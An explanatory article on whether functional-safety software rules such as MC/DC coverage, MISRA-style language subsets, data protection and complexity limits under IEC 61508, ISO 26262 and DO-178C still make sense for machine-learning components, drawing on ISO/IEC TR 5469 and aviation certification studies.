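# Whether functional-safety software rules such as MC/DC and restricted language subsets remain valid for systems containing machine learning

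## The software rules and the parts of an ML component

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Examples of such systems include the light curtain that stops a press when a hand comes too near, a car's brake controller, and the interlocking that keeps two trains off the same stretch of track. Software now does much of this work, and the engineers who build it follow published standards with detailed rules on writing and testing programs. Under these rules, they use only a restricted part of the programming language, measure how much of the code the tests exercise, guard stored data against corruption, and keep each piece of the program small and simple.

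Committees drew up those rules for programs that people write. In machine learning (ML), a training procedure fits a mathematical function, often a neural network, to a collection of examples, and the resulting logic is stored as a long list of numbers that no person chose. Carmakers use ML components to recognise pedestrians, and developers in other safety-related industries want to use them too. Engineers disagree about which of the older rules are still useful for these components. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what each rule was for and how much of an ML component is ordinary software.

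### Why the standards regulate development

A pressure switch fails because it corrodes or wears. Engineers can't predict when a particular switch will fail, but a thousand of them fail at a steady rate that can be measured and used in calculations. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, calls this a random hardware failure. A mailing-list post, *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes the standard's definition, which notes that engineers can predict the rates of such failures with reasonable accuracy, whereas systematic failures "by their very nature, cannot be accurately predicted".

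Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the term as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove. Every software failure is systematic because code does not wear out. A wrong line gives the wrong answer whenever the same input and internal state recur. Every copy has the same fault, so a spare computer running the same program offers no protection against such failures.

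This matters because safety targets are numerical. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the permitted probability of failure as between one in 100 and one in ten demands at SIL 1, and between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4. An engineer can add up the failure rates of switches, relays and valves and compare the total with the permitted range, but the program that links them has no such rate to include.

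A developer can establish a failure rate by testing the program, but only up to a point. If the software fails on a fraction *p* of demands, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent demands is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.01, the tester needs 0.99ⁿ to fall to 0.05, which takes about 300 failure-free demands. Stricter targets require many more. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), the Bureau of Indian Standards' printing of the 2000 edition of IEC 61508's catalogue of techniques (since replaced by a 2010 edition), gives 690,000 failure-free demands for a rate below one in 100,000 at 99.9% confidence. The specification must stay unchanged throughout, and the demands must follow a known profile. According to the catalogue, a service record is only rarely enough as the sole evidence.

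Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) wrote in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, which NASA published for the aviation industry, that the statistical methods of quality assurance that work for physical devices do not apply to software at all. This position is stricter than that of IEC 61508, which allows arguments from a service record, but both lead to the same practice, in which the standards regulate development work instead of assigning probabilities to design errors. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, called this the "safety assurance principle", meaning that if developers build software with enough rigour, the remaining risk from its failures will be acceptable.

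Safety engineers still argue over the inference that following the software rules lowers the probability of failure. The standards contain no formula that converts a coverage figure or a ban on pointers into a failure probability. Each rule is justified by the mistake it is meant to prevent or expose. If that justification does not hold for some part of a system, a developer can comply with the rule without making that part safer.

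### The standards and their integrity levels

IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in general, and several industry standards derive from it. One of these, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, and the label QM for requirements that need only ordinary quality management. EN 50716, for railway software, uses SIL 1 to 4, with a "basic integrity" grade below them. DO-178C, for airborne software, sets its levels by the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft, from DAL D up to DAL A, where the effect is catastrophic. In American defence procurement, MIL-STD-882E combines the severity of a mishap with the degree of control that software has over it to give a software criticality index from 1, the strictest, to 5. The British Def Stan 00-056 and its companion 00-055 rely less on fixed levels and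 require the contractor to present a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 stands until the third edition is issued, which the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists as expected in early 2027. Voting on the third edition of the software part closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a catalogue entry that still lists the text as in development. The draft scope published by BSI shows that the new edition also introduces technology classes for artificial intelligence.

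Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 software methods in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, including eight coding guidelines, ten practices for designing and implementing a unit of code, and three coverage measures for unit tests. For each ASIL, the standard highly recommends a method, recommends it, or makes no recommendation for or against it. Some methods prevent faults, others find existing faults, and the rest let the system tolerate a fault without causing harm. The four families of rules below mostly prevent or find faults, although data protection also helps the system tolerate them.

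### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of the code a set of tests has exercised. Under the aviation standard, testers derive their tests from the requirements, run them, and only then check which parts of the code the tests reached. Any unreached branch needs an explanation: the testers missed a case, someone left out a requirement, or the branch does not belong in the program. Hayhurst and colleagues quote the official list of purposes for structural coverage. The only one that requirements-based testing cannot serve alone is supporting the claim that the program has no unintended functions, because tests built only from requirements may never run code that corresponds to no requirement.

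Statement coverage requires tests to run every statement at least once. Decision coverage also requires every decision to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires each condition to take both values and to change the decision's outcome by itself. Under the DO-178C definitions given in *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (Zaeske, Albini and colleagues, 2024), a condition is a true-or-false expression with no logical operator inside it except "not", and a decision is a true-or-false expression built from conditions with any number of operators, including none. A decision need not be at a branch. If a program computes "A and B" on one line and acts on the stored result twenty lines later, the first line still contains a decision. CAST-10, a position paper by certification authorities, rejected the narrower reading that only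 expressions at branches count.

Take the decision *(A and B) or C*, which LDRA's *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage (MC/DC) in embedded software*, a tool vendor's guide, uses as its example, and give it a job. A controller must stop a pump if the pressure is high (A) and the relief valve is shut (B), or if somebody has pressed the stop button (C). Three conditions allow eight combinations of true (T) and false (F). Four of them are enough for MC/DC:

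| Test | A: pressure high | B: valve shut | C: button pressed | Pump stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

Each condition needs a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. For A, the pair is TTF and FTF. In both tests the valve stays shut and nobody touches the button, so only the change in pressure determines whether the pump stops. The pair for B is TTF and TFF, and the pair for C is TFF and TFT.

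Pressure can affect the decision only when the valve is shut and the button is untouched, so A has only one possible pair of tests. The same reasoning applies to B, and together the two pairs fix three of the tests. The button matters whenever A and B are not both true, so C could use FTF and FTT instead, which gives a second set of four. In general, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests for *n* conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. A weaker measure might require only that the decision come out both true and false. TTF and FTF are enough for that, but a program that ignored the valve and the button would pass them.

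Code can achieve full MC/DC and still contain a logic error. If the programmer misplaces the bracket and writes *A and (B or C)*, the stop button works only while the pressure is high. All four tests in the table still pass, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. Replacing TFT with FTT, in which someone presses the button at normal pressure, exposes the fault. A tester who starts from the requirement that the button always stops the pump would probably think of that case. This is why the rules require testers to derive tests from requirements and use coverage only to check those tests.

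Needing fewer tests matters because some real decisions have many conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduced a count of the logical expressions in five airborne units with DAL A software. Of some 20,000 expressions, about four in five had a single condition, but 42 had sixteen or more, and two of those had at least 36. Testing every combination of 36 inputs at a hundred tests a second would take almost 22 years, whereas 37 tests can be enough to satisfy MC/DC.

 

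The standards generally reserve MC/DC for their upper levels, but the thresholds differ. DO-178C requires MC/DC at DAL A and only decision coverage at DAL B. ISO 26262 recommends MC/DC at ASIL A to C and highly recommends it at ASIL D. For IEC 61508, an assessor's checklist from the 61508 Association (2023) requires tests to cover every entry point at all levels, every statement from SIL 2, every branch from SIL 3, and 100% MC/DC at SIL 4, with a recorded justification for any shortfall. EN 50128, the railway standard that EN 50716 replaced, recommends "compound condition" coverage most strongly at SIL 3 and 4. The defence standards set no MC/DC threshold of their own. NASA is the strictest. Its *Code Coverage for Safety Critical Software* requires 100% MC/DC for every safety-critical component, regardless of project size.

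### Language subsets

General-purpose programming languages contain features that are convenient but hard to check. A language subset forbids or restricts those features. MISRA C, the best-known subset, began in the car industry. The 61508 Association's checklist includes a safer subset for any safety software in C or C++, and the subset becomes stricter as the SIL rises.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' text gives a specific reason for each of the usual prohibitions. One prohibition covers dynamic objects, which are data that the program places in memory while running. Their location depends on the state of the system at that moment, so a compiler or other offline tool cannot check it beforehand. If memory runs short, the program may overwrite another variable. Allocating all memory in advance prevents this error.

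Pointers are variables that hold memory addresses, and a wrong address lets a program read or change data it shouldn't. The catalogue permits pointer arithmetic only if the program first checks type and range. Recursion, in which a routine calls itself, uses more memory with each call. The catalogue accepts it only if a clear criterion makes the depth predictable, while MISRA C forbids it.

The common aim of the rules is analysability. A reviewer or a tool should be able to determine, without running the program, how much memory it will use, how long it can take and which data it can alter. The rules do not cover whether the program's purpose is sensible, so a MISRA-compliant routine can still stop the wrong pump.

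### Data protection

In functional safety, data protection means guarding safety-related data against corruption, loss or unintended change, not keeping personal data private. For example, a bit in memory may flip, a message may arrive garbled or late, or a technician may load an outdated settings file.

Some measures detect changes to data. The program stores a few extra bits computed from the data, then recomputes them later and compares the results. Some codes, such as Hamming codes, can also repair a limited number of wrong bits, but the catalogue advises that a safety system should normally discard faulty data, since only a predetermined fraction of errors can be corrected properly. Related rules restrict which code may write to the data by hiding key data behind a small set of access routines, so that no distant part of the code can alter them by accident.

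Another group of rules concerns whether the data were correct in the first place. Many safety products are general programs that an engineer adapts to one plant or vehicle by entering configuration data such as limits, delays and track layouts. A wrong limit can be as dangerous as a wrong line of code, so the 61508 Association's checklist includes checks that these data are complete, correct in value, consistent with the safety requirements and protected against unauthorised change.

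A check can serve one of these purposes without serving the other. A checksum shows that the pressure limit in memory is the one the engineer approved, but it can't detect that the engineer typed 160 instead of 16.0.

### Complexity control

The last family of rules limits the size, branching and interconnection of software parts. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, the aim is to break a system into "small comprehensible parts". A subprogram should be two to four screens long, with one task, one entry and one exit, and its interface should carry only the parameters it needs. A module should have few possible paths, and the relation between its inputs and outputs should be as simple as possible. Programmers should also avoid branching on complex calculations, which seems ill-suited as advice for neural networks.

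These limits help both people and tools. A reader can hold a short routine in mind and compare it with its specification. An analysis tool can follow all its paths, a tester can reach them, and a later change is less likely to disturb another part of the program. Page limits are only a proxy for simplicity, since a developer can cut a tangled routine into twenty short ones that remain just as tangled. This is why the rules on size come with rules on coupling, the degree to which modules depend on one another.

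### Inside an ML component

People often speak of "the AI" in a vehicle as one thing. For the purposes of these rules it is several, with different makers. Take a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images:

| Part | What it is | Who or what makes it | Runs in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sets | Images with labels marking the pedestrians, some for training and some for testing | People collect and select them, and people or software label them | No |
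| Model structure | The number, type and order of the network's layers | Engineers choose it, sometimes with an automated search | Yes |
| Training tools | The programs that adjust the model to the data, with their settings | People write them | No |
| Weights | The numbers that determine what the model computes | Training produces them | Yes, as stored data |
| Inference code | The software and libraries that apply the model to a new image | People write it, or a code generator does | Yes |
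| Input and output processing | Scaling the image beforehand, discarding weak detections afterwards | People write it | Yes |

The trained model consists of the structure and the weights. The ML component consists of that model, its inference code, and its input and output processing. Data sets and training tools shape the component's behavior but, like a compiler, are not deployed with it.

Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights and adjusts them repeatedly. In each round, the training program runs the model on some labelled examples and computes the loss *L*, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. It then works out how a small change in each weight *w* would affect the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, replacing *w* with *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small step size that an engineer has set. After many rounds the loss stops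 falling usefully, and the developer freezes the weights. People write the procedure, the model's structure and the measure of error, but training sets the weights, and an image network may have tens of millions of them.

The pump controller shows what this does to a program's logic. Count true as 1 and false as 0, and let the software stop the pump whenever

*w*₁A + *w*₂B + *w*₃C ≥ *t*.

With weights 1, 1 and 2 and a threshold *t* of 2, this line computes *(A and B) or C*, the correct rule. With weights 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 3, it computes *A and (B or C)*, the faulty rule with the useless stop button. The code is identical in both cases, so whether the controller is safe or dangerous depends only on the four numbers in memory. The code has no pointers or recursion, and its single decision contains a single condition.

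Software whose behaviour depends on stored numbers existed before machine learning, as in the configured safety products described above. An engineer who sets a pressure limit can explain what the number means and why it has that value, but in a network with millions of weights, hardly any single weight has a meaning a person could check against a requirement.

Training examples do not replace a requirement either. Suppose the training data for the pump consisted of the four cases in the MC/DC table. Both sets of weights fit all four perfectly, and the data gives no reason to prefer the safe set. With three switches, a developer can solve this by listing all eight combinations, but a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, too many to list. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, whereas a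 training set is necessarily incomplete and may not be representative. They add that fitting the data well does not count as verification, because the training process itself makes the model agree with its examples, as far as the model and the algorithm allow.

Developers test a trained model on images it has not seen and report its error rate, a measurement the standards did without for ordinary code. The error rate is reliable only to the extent that the test images resemble what the system meets on the road. Salay and Czarnecki note that safety-critical cases are often rare and so may be scarce in the data, and that conditions in use can drift from those in the training set.

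## The view that the rules still apply to the code that runs the model

Developers usually train and test a network on large computers, then convert it to run on the much smaller one inside the vehicle or machine. If the converted program calculates even slightly differently, the error rate measured in testing may no longer hold. Engineers who defend the existing software rules can begin their argument with this risk. Whether or not the rules suit the network's weights, a program has to multiply the weights by the image, and engineers already know how to write and check such programs.

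### Ordinary code and ordinary bugs

To save memory and time, developers often store weights and inputs as whole numbers between −127 and 127. The inference code multiplies each weight by its input and adds up the products. The largest possible product is 127 × 127, or 16,129. If a programmer keeps the running total in a 16-bit variable, which can hold nothing above 32,767, two such products fit, but three add up to 48,387, and on most processors the total wraps round to −17,149. The software would then treat a patch of the image that matches the pattern for a pedestrian as closely as possible as strong evidence that nobody is there.

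Training did not cause this bug, and the test images may never trigger it, since few patches produce three products of that size in a row. IEC 61508's coding rule against automatic type conversion would catch it. In such a conversion, the compiler silently fits a value of one type into another. A checking tool can find the offending line without running the program. Limits on pointers similarly help guard against input processing that reads past the edge of the image. The ban on dynamic objects prevents output processing from allocating more memory for each detection until none is left.

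ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces in full, makes the general case. As a technical report, it gives information and advice, and nobody can claim compliance with it as with a standard. It separates a model's structure from its parameters, which for a neural network are the weights. It argues that a structure without weights holds hardly any knowledge of the application and so resembles a software library or a compiler, which IEC 61508 already covers. The same principles can therefore cover the implementation of the structure and the software that translates the structure and weights into a form the computer can run.

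The drafters argue by analogy rather than from bug counts, but the analogy is good. A routine that multiplies two matrices has a short, complete specification, and a tester can work out the right answer by other means. Tests derived from requirements, with coverage as a check on them, are therefore as useful here as in a brake controller. It is much harder to test against a requirement such as "detect every pedestrian".

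In some ways, inference code is easier to bring under the rules than much conventional software. A typical image network performs the same operations in the same order whatever the picture shows, so engineers can reserve its memory in advance and set a firm limit on its running time. TR 5469 therefore treats static resource allocation, guaranteed cycle times and worst-case timing analysis as applicable.

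Few engineers would dispute any of this. They disagree about how far it establishes the safety of the whole component, because correct inference code will run dangerous weights just as accurately as safe ones.

### Usage levels and technology classes

To divide up the problem, TR 5469's drafters ask what the AI does in the system and how well existing standards can deal with it. Their answer to the first question is a usage level:

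| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A detector that triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Runs in a safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions | A diagnostic function |
| B1, B2 | Serves only during development, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decision-making | An offline support tool |
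| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the safety system has to act |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it | Software that a hypervisor keeps apart from the safety software |

The technology class is the answer to the second question. In class I, developers can build and review the technology using existing functional-safety standards. In class II, those standards provide only part of what is necessary, but developers can identify other methods to provide the rest. In class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough.

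At usage levels A1 to C, a developer can therefore apply the existing standards to class I technology, but must add requirements for class II and has no recognised route for class III. At level D, the existing standards are enough for every class, because the separation protects the safety function whatever the AI does. Level D is also the only level at which the scheme allows a model to keep learning in service.

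A single component can contain elements of different classes. The drafters give the example of a neural network built on C++ libraries. The libraries are class I because a reviewer can check them systematically against IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard. The deep-learning model is more likely to be class II or III.

According to TR 5469, engineers can sometimes treat a trained model as class I if they can analyse and verify its parameters after training. The pump controller with four stored numbers would probably qualify, since anyone can check its answer for all eight input combinations, but an image network with millions of weights would not. The class depends on whether people can check the finished function against its requirement, however it was produced. This weakens the common assumption that the old rules apply to everything a person wrote and to nothing else.

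### What Annex A makes of each rule

Annex A of TR 5469 works through the technique tables in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, with a comment on nearly every entry. The drafters distinguish elements that are the same in every application, such as libraries in CUDA C++ (the language for programming Nvidia's graphics processors), from elements that depend on the application, chiefly the model. Their verdicts on the rules discussed here are as follows:

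| Rules in IEC 61508-3 | Libraries | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable language, strong typing, language subset | Applicable | "Very difficult" |
| Coding standards, including limits on pointers, recursion and dynamic objects | Applicable | "Very difficult" |
| Structural coverage, from entry points up to MC/DC | Applicable | Applicable to the code describing the model, though less expressive |
| Limits on module size and complexity | Applicable | Applicable to the code describing the model, with size and complexity redefined |
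| Error-detecting codes | Applicable | Applicable |

The drafters add that, for the measures on programming languages, the code running on the target computer still fulfils their aim, even where the measures do not suit the rest of the AI system. This is right about memory, timing and access to data, which a reviewer can analyse without knowing the weights, but it does not help a reviewer predict what the program will decide. The drafters also concede that the prohibitions on dynamic objects and variables sometimes do not suit modern object-oriented programming. Machine learning does not cause this problem, but ML developers face it because they rely on large C++ libraries.

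The value of coverage differs between a general-purpose library and "the code describing the model", the program text that sets out which layer follows which. A library contains many decisions because it may support dozens of layer types and several number formats, of which one network uses a few. When testers run that network and measure coverage, they find all the branches it never reached, so coverage still serves its original purpose of exposing code that no requirement calls for. The code describing the model may be little more than a list of layers, so full coverage shows only that each layer ran. The drafters acknowledge that coverage is less expressive for such code and that testers may struggle to cover the range of possible inputs.

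The drafters propose measuring complexity by the number of nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code, because deep networks do not typically branch. They set no limit for any of these, so an assessor who accepts the new measure still has none to enforce.

In some of the other entries, the answer depends on which part of the component is in question. According to the annex, verified software matters for inference but not for collecting data. Certified tools are hard to find because developers rely on commercial products. The annex distinguishes TensorFlow, which developers use to build and train models, from TensorRT, which converts a finished model for use. It describes TensorRT as certified. Formal proof works for portions of the code but hardly ever for a whole AI application.

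In the entry on safety requirements, the drafters ask how anyone could define every case of a pedestrian, such as a person in a wheelchair. They point out that existing standards for person-detecting sensors avoid this problem by requiring a certain number of pixels or measurement samples to return a value within a stated tolerance, whatever technology the sensor uses. Testers can measure this, but a sensor can meet the tolerance on every sample and still miss somebody whose shape the specification does not cover.

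Other verdicts are less convincing. The annex lists "stateless" design, in which a program keeps no information from one run to the next, as inappropriate for AI elements, without giving a reason. Yet a simple image network with frozen weights is clearly stateless, since the same image gives the same output regardless of earlier inputs. Dozens of other entries state only that a technique is applicable to AI as well. These entries record the judgement of a committee of specialists and don't provide evidence that the techniques find faults in ML components.

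### The limit to class I

A note at the start of Annex A limits that annex to class I elements. Annex B covers class II elements and contains two worked examples, both involving neural networks that the drafters place in class II.

One is a camera-based perception network in a car, at usage level A1. The other is in a mobile robot that carries materials around a warehouse. The robot's cameras feed a neural network that produces a depth image, in which each point records a distance. Other software turns the depth image into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything has come too close, and stops the motor if it has. The drafters apply new methods only to the network and its depth image, and leave the remaining components to existing standards.

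Because of the note, a developer cannot cite Annex A to argue that full MC/DC of a neural network's code makes the network acceptable. The entries marked "very difficult" or "less expressive" for models are side remarks in an annex about something else. The narrower argument for keeping the old rules still holds, and the robot example supports it, because most of the components in that design stay under those rules.

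Annex B also shows what developers would have to add. For the car, it lists seven properties that the network should have. These concern, for instance, whether the network is operating within the conditions it was trained for and whether small disturbances can change its output. The worked table covers one property, specifiability, which means how well developers can specify what the network should recognise. Its entries concern the amount and type of data, how the data is spread over road types and weather, and the quality of labels. In a sample labelling policy, two people annotate each image independently, and a third also annotates a random 10%. For the robot, the worked property is verifiability, and the evidence includes test plans, independent review and a rule set in advance for when testing may stop.

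None of the four families of software rules appears in those two tables. The class II verdict depends on the existence of suitable methods, yet the analysis works through only one of seven properties for the car and one of six for the robot. Neither table contains a pass mark, so a developer could accept the classification and still not know how much evidence an assessor would want.

The boundary between the classes is also less clear than the scheme suggests. TR 5469's diagram of an ML system places the model among the elements that need new properties and the executable machine code among those that existing standards can handle. Once a compiler has translated the model, however, the machine code and the model are the same function in two notations. Defenders of the old rules are right that an assessor can apply them to the machine code to establish that the translation is faithful and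 that the program stays within its memory and time limits. But a safety function must also behave correctly, for example by stopping for somebody in a wheelchair, and applying the rules does not establish that it will.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The classes are moving from an advisory report into the main standard. The draft of Part 4, which IEC circulated in February 2025, adds definitions of "software technology classes". The 2025 draft scope of Part 1 on BSI's site applies the standard to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms only in combination with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The clause does not mention class III. A note allows engineers to use safety integrity levels (SILs) for the hardware that runs software of any class, so a processor's SIL would imply nothing about the network running on it.

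The software part is less clear. Its draft scope, also on BSI's site, states that the part applies to class I, then lists classes II and III after a semicolon, with no verb to show whether they are included. Given the wording of Part 1, the committee is very unlikely to have meant to include class III on the same terms as class I.

The third edition had not been published as of early December 2026. Albania's standards directorate records that the software part reached the formal approval stage on 1 June, and voting on that part and Part 1 closed on the same day in November. Normally only editorial details change at this stage, so the wording on the classes is probably fixed. The public catalogue entries do not include that wording, so the 2025 drafts remain the best guide to it.

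The published list of changes suggests that the new edition will contain little of its own on AI. IEC (2026) describes the change in Part 1 as a clarification of scope covering AI, human factors and security, with related requirements limited to hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. The two hazard-analysis clauses that the list cites concern human factors and security, so AI seems to be covered only by the outside guidance. For the software part, Genorma lists a separate annex on "data driven systems". This annex appears to concern configured products, which the standard has long covered, rather than machine learning, because its headings in the 2025 draft of that part refer to systems with few or many configurable parameters. The same draft keeps the tables of techniques, including the one on coding standards.

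Much therefore depends on TS 22440, which is to have three parts. Part 1 contains the requirements, and ISO/IEC registered the project for it in May 2024. Part 2 offers guidance, and ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* gives it a scope close to TR 5469's, including the use of conventional safety functions to guard an AI system. Part 3 contains examples and was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. If the new IEC 61508 appears on schedule with the draft wording, it may cover a manufacturer's class II network only together with a specification that is still unfinished.

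### A neural network under DO-178C

Aviation researchers have tested the continuity view more directly by working out how far a neural network could comply with the existing standard as written. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) went through DO-178C objective by objective for a network at DAL D. They assumed that training ends before the network enters service and that the conventional software around it follows DO-178C.

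DAL D is for software whose failure would have only a minor effect, such as some extra work for the crew. Under DO-178C, developers write requirements in two layers. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them. At DAL D, the objectives for low-level requirements and source code do not apply. Neither does structural coverage, which starts at DAL C with statement coverage and becomes stricter at B and A. The developer has to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements. Because a failure would have little effect, the authorities accept tests of the program's external behavior and do not require an account of its internal structure.

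Dmitriev and colleagues designed a workflow to address this gap. Engineers first write ordinary textual requirements for the function, then train the network as part of system development, outside the software process. They give the trained model to the programmers as a finished design with the status of low-level requirements. A network consists of simple arithmetic, so a programmer can turn it into code directly, perhaps with some extra text to specify the mathematical library. The idea comes from DO-331, the DO-178C supplement for model-based development, in which engineers commonly express a design as an executable model and derive the code from it.

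The opaque part of the system now sits in the one layer of requirements that nobody has to inspect at DAL D. The remaining objectives work out as follows:

| What DO-178C asks for at DAL D | How the workflow deals with it |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements exist | Engineers write them as text and develop the model from them |
| They comply with the system requirements and trace to them | Automatically, since one set of requirements serves as both |
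| They are accurate and consistent | Conventional review |
| The software has an architecture | The network counts as a single component |
| The program meets the high-level requirements in normal and abnormal conditions | Conventional tests, with a check that every requirement has tests |
| The program loads and runs on the target computer | Conventional integration tests |
| Parameter data files are correct and complete | Does not arise, because the workflow does not store the weights as parameter data |

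Most of these answers are sound. Planning, configuration management and quality assurance also still apply, though the large data sets need some extra care. The researchers conclude that a developer could meet every applicable objective with standard methods.

The answer in the last row deserves more scrutiny because a file of weights fits the description of a parameter data file well. Such a file, for example a configuration table, changes how software behaves without any change to the program. DO-178C requires the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from a parameter data file. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they treat the weights as part of the design. At DAL D, this leaves the developer with no objective to meet for the weights, although the numbers and the behaviour are the same under either classification. The workflow complies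 with the standard as written, but partly because of this classification, which an authority could reasonably question.

From DAL C upwards, inspection covers the design layer, which causes problems for neural networks. Developers must trace low-level requirements to high-level ones, but nobody can match particular weights to particular functions. They must also verify that the low-level requirements are accurate and consistent, which reviewers cannot do by reading a network. Running the model on test data could help with this verification, much as simulation does under DO-331, but it would not solve the tracing problem.

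The third problem is coverage, which has two parts in DO-178C. Testers must show that the tests cover all the requirements, which they cannot do when the model itself serves as a set of requirements. They must also measure the structural coverage of the code. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this achievable for a network but unrepresentative, because the behaviour lies in the weights. Structural coverage is thus one of the few objectives at the higher levels that a network can easily meet, but meeting it provides little assurance. The researchers call for additional activities to find unintended functions but do not say what those activities should be.

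Many networks run on graphics processors, but the European guidance on using these processors in aircraft covers only cockpit displays. This creates no extra objectives at DAL D, although the many-core design of these chips is a separate certification problem.

### The runway sign classifier

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), by Dmitriev, Schumann and three other researchers, describes a system that uses a deep neural network to find and classify airport signs in images. The signs tell a taxiing crew where the aircraft is and where a runway begins, so a system that reads them could help prevent an aircraft from entering a runway by mistake. An earlier version of the classifier had met the objectives of DAL D, and the paper makes a case for DAL C, one level higher.

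The team based its case for DAL C on the architecture, using two dissimilar networks redundantly and adding data-management techniques specific to machine learning. ARP4754A, the aviation standard for whole systems, allows a function at one level to rest on two independent parts that each meet the level below, provided that no single failure of either part can cause the hazard by itself. A DAL C function can therefore consist of two DAL D networks, which are exempt from the objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage. Neither network has to satisfy the software objectives of DAL C, and the study does not show that a network could.

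It depends instead on whether the networks fail independently. Suppose each network misreads one image in a hundred. If the errors are unrelated, both fail on the same image about once in 10,000 images. If half of each network's errors fall on images that both misread, such as signs in fog or low sun, both fail about once in 200 images. Two teams who write separate programs can at least compare their reasoning, but two networks with different structures may have learned the same weakness from similar pictures. In its comments on redundancy, TR 5469 tells developers to consider diversity in the training data as well as in the algorithms. Its open questions for an automotive example include what diversity means for deep learning and how to ensure there is enough of it.

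The same technique is of little help for a function at DAL B. Two independent parts would each have to meet DAL C, and a network at DAL C would be subject to the objectives that the team had avoided. The alternative under ARP4754A is to develop one part to DAL B and the other to a lower level. At present, the part at DAL B would have to be conventional software, and the network would have to be the part at the lower level.

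## The view that the rules need rewriting for trained models

At DAL D, a network can comply with DO-178C because nobody has to inspect the part of the design that contains its weights. Some engineers see this as a sign that the standard needs to change. They argue that the software rules apply to a program that somebody wrote, while the logic of a trained model comes from data.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish many of aviation's technical standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first document, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), analyzes why developers cannot rely on the existing standards for AI. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a set of slides the committee later prepared for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists three assumptions behind those standards: engineers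 start from requirements, people design the software so that others can understand and audit it, and reviewers can trace the source code to the functions it serves. With a trained model, engineers start largely from data, nobody can directly understand the resulting design, and reviewers cannot trace the weights to any function.

### What a rule loses when the logic comes from data

A minor rule in ISO 26262 forbids programmers to use the same variable name for two purposes. If "limit" means a speed on one line and a distance on another, a reviewer may overlook a mistake. The rule is as useful in a pedestrian detector's inference code as anywhere else, but a loop that multiplies weights by pixels may need only half a dozen variables. A reviewer can confirm that they all have sensible names without knowing whether the system will detect a child behind a parked car.

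Testing also changes for trained models. For a known input, an ordinary program either gives the specified output or has a fixable bug. Salay and Czarnecki point out that ISO 26262 therefore treats every failed unit test as serious at every ASIL. A trained detector normally fails some of its tests. Engineers accept a low failure rate in hardware because wear is unavoidable, but the standard makes no such allowance for software. Almost no detector would pass under a strict reading, and a lenient reading leaves the developer to choose an acceptable error rate without guidance from the standard.

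Trained models are also harder to reassess after an update. When a programmer corrects one routine, an assessor can often work out which other routines the change affects and reuse the rest of the earlier assessment. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, note that a second training run may produce a different model even from the same data. The two models may behave alike but differ so much internally that an assessor can reuse little of the work done to examine the first.

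### Counting the techniques that no longer apply

Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in the software part of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. Of these, 34 concern the design, coding and testing of a single unit, and the rest concern the architecture that joins the units. The researchers sorted the 34 into three categories by how far each applies to a trained model.

Techniques in the first category apply without modification. Most are black-box methods, which do not require the tester to see inside the unit. In error guessing, for example, an experienced tester tries inputs likely to expose errors. Fault injection does require internal access, but it also belongs in this category because a tester can break connections in a network or randomly change its weights and observe the effect.

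The second category contains techniques that need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which a programmer leads colleagues through the code step by step. Nobody can do this with a list of weights, but tools that help people interpret the model might make it possible.

Techniques in the third category are tied to program code and have no counterpart in a trained model. The researchers give the rule on variable names as an example. About 40% of the 34 unit-level techniques fall into this category, as does about the same share of those the standard recommends most strongly. Many of the highly recommended techniques apply directly, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

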